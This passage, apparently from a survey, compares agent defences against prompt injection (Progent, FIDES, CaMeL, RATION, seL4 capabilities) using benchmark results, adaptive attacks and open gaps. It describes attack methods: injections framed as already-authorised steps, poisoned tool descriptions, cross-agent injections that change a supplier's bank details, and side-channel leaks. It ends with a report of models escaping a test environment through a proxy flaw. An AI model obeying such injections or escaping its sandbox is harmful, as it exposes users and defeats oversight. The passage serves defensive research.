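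The policy model reads tool results too, so an injection might persuade it to add such a rule. Progent therefore compares each new policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, a solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

If this holds, the update adds no permissions and takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval. In tests, 6% of updates did.

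The solver can determine that an update adds a permission, but not whether the user would want it. Alice's list and the stranger's instruction both arrive by email and both lead to a request for more tools, so whoever approves the requests has to judge which one the user would want.

### What AgentDojo measures

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking, travel booking and Slack. The original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. Each security test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal, and the attacker's text is placed where untrusted text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that a program then checks the simulated environment to see whether, for example, an email was sent or money was transferred.

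Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues approved every added permission automatically to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore measures how well a language model writes policies, and the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to it. With only the initial policy and no updates, attack success was 2.5%. With a human reviewer, it was 0%, but the reviewer acted as a security-conscious user who would never, for instance, allow payments to arbitrary recipients.

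FIDES stopped every attack, according to its developers. Injections succeeded 152 times against a plain agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off. With the policies on, AgentDojo's scoring program counted three successes, which Costa and colleagues discounted as misjudged or permitted by the policy. FIDES then completed 50% of its tasks, averaged over the four settings, compared with 84% for the plain agent without any policy. It completed more tasks than the plain agent under the same kind of policy, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with the reasoning model o1.

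According to Narisetty and colleagues, the published result for CaMeL with the reasoning model o3 is 77% of tasks completed, against 84% for an undefended agent, with no successful injection inside its threat model. With o3, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. The loss in completed tasks was much larger with GPT-4o. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, quote CaMeL's published figure of 53.6% and measured 83.0% for an undefended agent. Much of this loss thus seems to depend on how well the planner writes programs, and should shrink as models improve.

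A score of zero on AgentDojo is weaker evidence of security than it looks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also reached 0% with an ordinary filter, a language model that deletes suspicious text from tool results, and their agent completed 74% of its tasks. Adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken this kind of defence. The researchers conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak and some of its success measures are flawed. *AgentDojo* describes its own attacks as relatively simple and suggests adding stronger ones.

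### The same systems on harder benchmarks

In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL and Progent on four benchmarks, AgentDojo, ASB, AgentDyn and DTap. ASB covers ten kinds of agent. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent must revise its plan as it learns more. DTap covers 14 fields of work, and its attacks were generated by an automated red-teaming agent. In the table, "attacks" is the share of attacks that succeeded, and "tasks" is the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

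| Benchmark | No defence: attacks / tasks | CaMeL: attacks / tasks | Progent: attacks / tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 62.5% / 86.0% | 0.2% / 42.5% | 7.1% / 80.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% / 77.8% | 19.0% / 44.8% | 0.7% / 81.0% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% / 68.3% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 2.2% / 6.7% |
| DTap | 38.7% / 80.7% | 28.4% / 68.7% | 31.1% / 77.1% |

CaMeL's 0.2% attack success rate on AgentDyn is weak evidence of security, because an agent that completes none of its tasks gives an attacker few actions to redirect. On DTap, CaMeL and Progent kept most of their usefulness but stopped only a minority of the attacks. Progent also used about 2.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent in DTap's telecom setting.

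Du and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, tested their own system, RATION, against its rivals. RATION limits both particular calls and the total number of calls, so an agent can't restart a service repeatedly just because each restart is allowed. It did better than CaMeL and Progent in most of these comparisons, though the team had to rebuild some of the competing systems because no code was available. Even so, the drop on AgentDyn is too large to blame on small differences in setup, and it fits the known weakness of systems that must decide early what an agent will need.

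### An attacker who knows about the monitor

Adaptive attacks broke twelve defences that rely on prompts, training, filters or secrets. Those defences had earlier passed fixed tests, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that monitors have mostly passed only tests of that kind. They tried an adaptive attack on one monitor, Progent. The injected text presented the malicious action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, to try to get the policy model to add a rule allowing it.

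Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence, 4.2% with Progent and 2.6% with Progent under the adaptive attack. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, served as the agent and also wrote the policies. The test covered eight user tasks in each of three settings and used a single attack template. In the office setting, no attack worked even on the undefended agent, so only the banking and Slack settings could show any effect.

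The published percentages amount to 17 successes for the ordinary attack and 13 for the adaptive one, in 336 runs on banking and Slack tasks. That difference is too small to show that either attack works better. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite wording aimed at the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the adaptive attack's weakness explains its low figure as much as the defence's strength does. They did not test a gradient-based attack. They also did not test an attack that uses only tools the policy already allows, which is the obvious way around a monitor.

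On this model, the defence also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and took about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Shi and colleagues had run three adaptive attacks of their own on Progent with GPT-4o, again approving every new permission, and the attack success rate rose only slightly. Du and colleagues optimised attacks against RATION and then replayed them on other systems, with less reassuring results. In DTap's telecom setting, one set of these attacks succeeded 64.5% of the time with no defence, 51.2% against Progent and 47.0% against CaMeL, although nobody had adapted it to either defence.

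Most of the attacks that beat RATION altered tool descriptions, the short texts that tell a model what each tool does. The threat models of RATION and FIDES both treat these descriptions as trusted. When Du and colleagues restored the original descriptions before each run, the success rate of this set of attacks against RATION fell from 12.0% to 1.2%. They did not report the same test for CaMeL or Progent. The result therefore points more to a problem with what developers choose to trust than to a failure of the monitors' logic.

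### Permissions enforced by a kernel

A monitor is also only as reliable as the software it runs on. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) moved enforcement into the kernel, the core of an operating system. seL4 is a small kernel, about 10,000 lines long, with machine-checked proofs that its code meets its specification. A program on seL4 can use a resource only if it holds a capability for it, a permission that no program can forge.

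In this design, each agent runs in its own compartment and holds one capability for each tool function its task needs. Alhindi tested this on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks with GPT-4o-mini, running each of 249 attack cases three times. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent held every capability and 7% when it held only the necessary ones. The kernel blocked all 2,095 calls that the fooled model attempted without the required capability.

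Without attacks, the agent completed 58% of its tasks instead of 68%. The difference isn't statistically significant, but a test with only 37 tasks could easily miss a real loss of that size.

Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed, so the results didn't depend on whether a model obeyed the attacker. When the script held every capability, it succeeded in 248 of 249 cases. With the restricted set, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks. The other 67 used only functions that the user's own task required. In the tests with a real model, about half of the attacks that got through were payments. An agent that has to pay a bill needs the payment function, and the capability doesn't specify who receives the money.

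Alhindi took the list of necessary functions from the benchmark's solutions. This is a best case, since a developer has to guess which functions are necessary. The prototype also ran on emulated hardware in a configuration that seL4's proofs don't cover.

A group of agents can have too many capabilities even when each agent has few. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers an injection that is stored in a database and passes from one agent to another. Alhindi built a team of five agents that pay a company's suppliers. Each agent satisfied Meta's Rule of Two by itself, but text from an email could pass between agents to one that could change bank details. In 7 of 40 runs, a malicious email led the agents to change a supplier's account. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the emails with a simple parser that passed on only invoice numbers, order numbers, totals and supplier names, and the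 attack failed in all 40 runs.

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, gave separate permissions to each agent in a programming team. An agent that runs tests can read a poisoned test result, but it can't edit the source code, so it can't carry out the injected instruction. The injected action occurred in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 to 47 under three less specific arrangements, and the team completed about as many repairs. The trial had only five repair tasks.

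### What the monitors let through

An injection can do harm without causing any forbidden action. For example, a poisoned document can make the quarantined model write a false summary, which the agent delivers to the user through permitted tool calls. A user who acts on the summary may then do what the attacker wanted. The CaMeL paper lists such attacks as outside the system's goals, and Progent doesn't cover them either. Progent also can't stop an attacker who steers the agent towards one legitimate option over another. Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks of this type from Progent's evaluation, both of which promote a different but genuine hotel, arguing that even a person couldn't recognise the manipulation.

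Permitted actions can have effects that the rule doesn't describe. Bouras and colleagues point out that an agent allowed to run a project's tests can run whatever code those tests contain. They recommend putting the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, as well as restricting its actions with rules.

Side channels can still leak confidential information. Suppose an agent's program fetches a public web page only if a private message mentions a merger. The request contains nothing secret, so checking the tags on its arguments does not flag it, but the page's owner can learn about the merger from the visit. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks against their own system, one through an indirect dependency of this general kind and one through an error that the attacker triggers. FIDES, by design, does not prevent such leaks.

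The labels may be wrong, as they are when a user pastes an attacker's text into a trusted message. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but no real company has a list of where attackers will write. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so a developer who forgets a label creates a vulnerability without any warning.

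Policies can also be wrong. Most of Progent's failures on ASB occurred because the policy model allowed an attacker's tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a tool the task needed. When people who knew which tools were safe wrote the rules, attack success fell to 0%.

When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, the system usually asks the user, so security then depends on the user's judgment rather than the model's. People who receive many such requests get tired and start to approve them without reading, and an attacker can word an injection so that the request looks routine.

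The most serious gap is tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. For example, "Pay this bill as the attached letter says" requires the agent to obey untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) says that a system with a separate planner and reader can't solve tasks in which untrusted data determines the sequence of actions. Costa and colleagues found that what the agent reads determines the right steps in about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks, but only 5% of its office tasks. Many of FIDES's failures in banking were deliberate refusals of such tasks. A yes-or-no answer helps when there are a few known branches, but not when the letter could ask for anything, which Narisetty and colleagues call the deepest open problem for such defences.

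### What developers say, and the controls in use

OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted by Narisetty and colleagues). This is compatible with the results above, because a monitor can guarantee that an injection never triggers a particular call even if the model remains as easy to fool as before.

The controls around agents in 2026 are mostly simpler than CaMeL. Alhindi says the usual arrangement is a tool filter or policy engine beside the agent, on top of a container or virtual machine that separates it from the rest of the computer. According to Bouras and colleagues, coding agents typically have one policy for a whole task, so every helper agent gets the same permissions. Some products can be extended with stricter controls. Pi, an open-source coding agent, lets an extension inspect each tool call and block it before it runs. Bouras and colleagues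 built their system on this feature without changing Pi. Progent can likewise run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools.

Containers and proxies are large pieces of software with flaws of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in its only outside connection, a proxy for downloading software packages.
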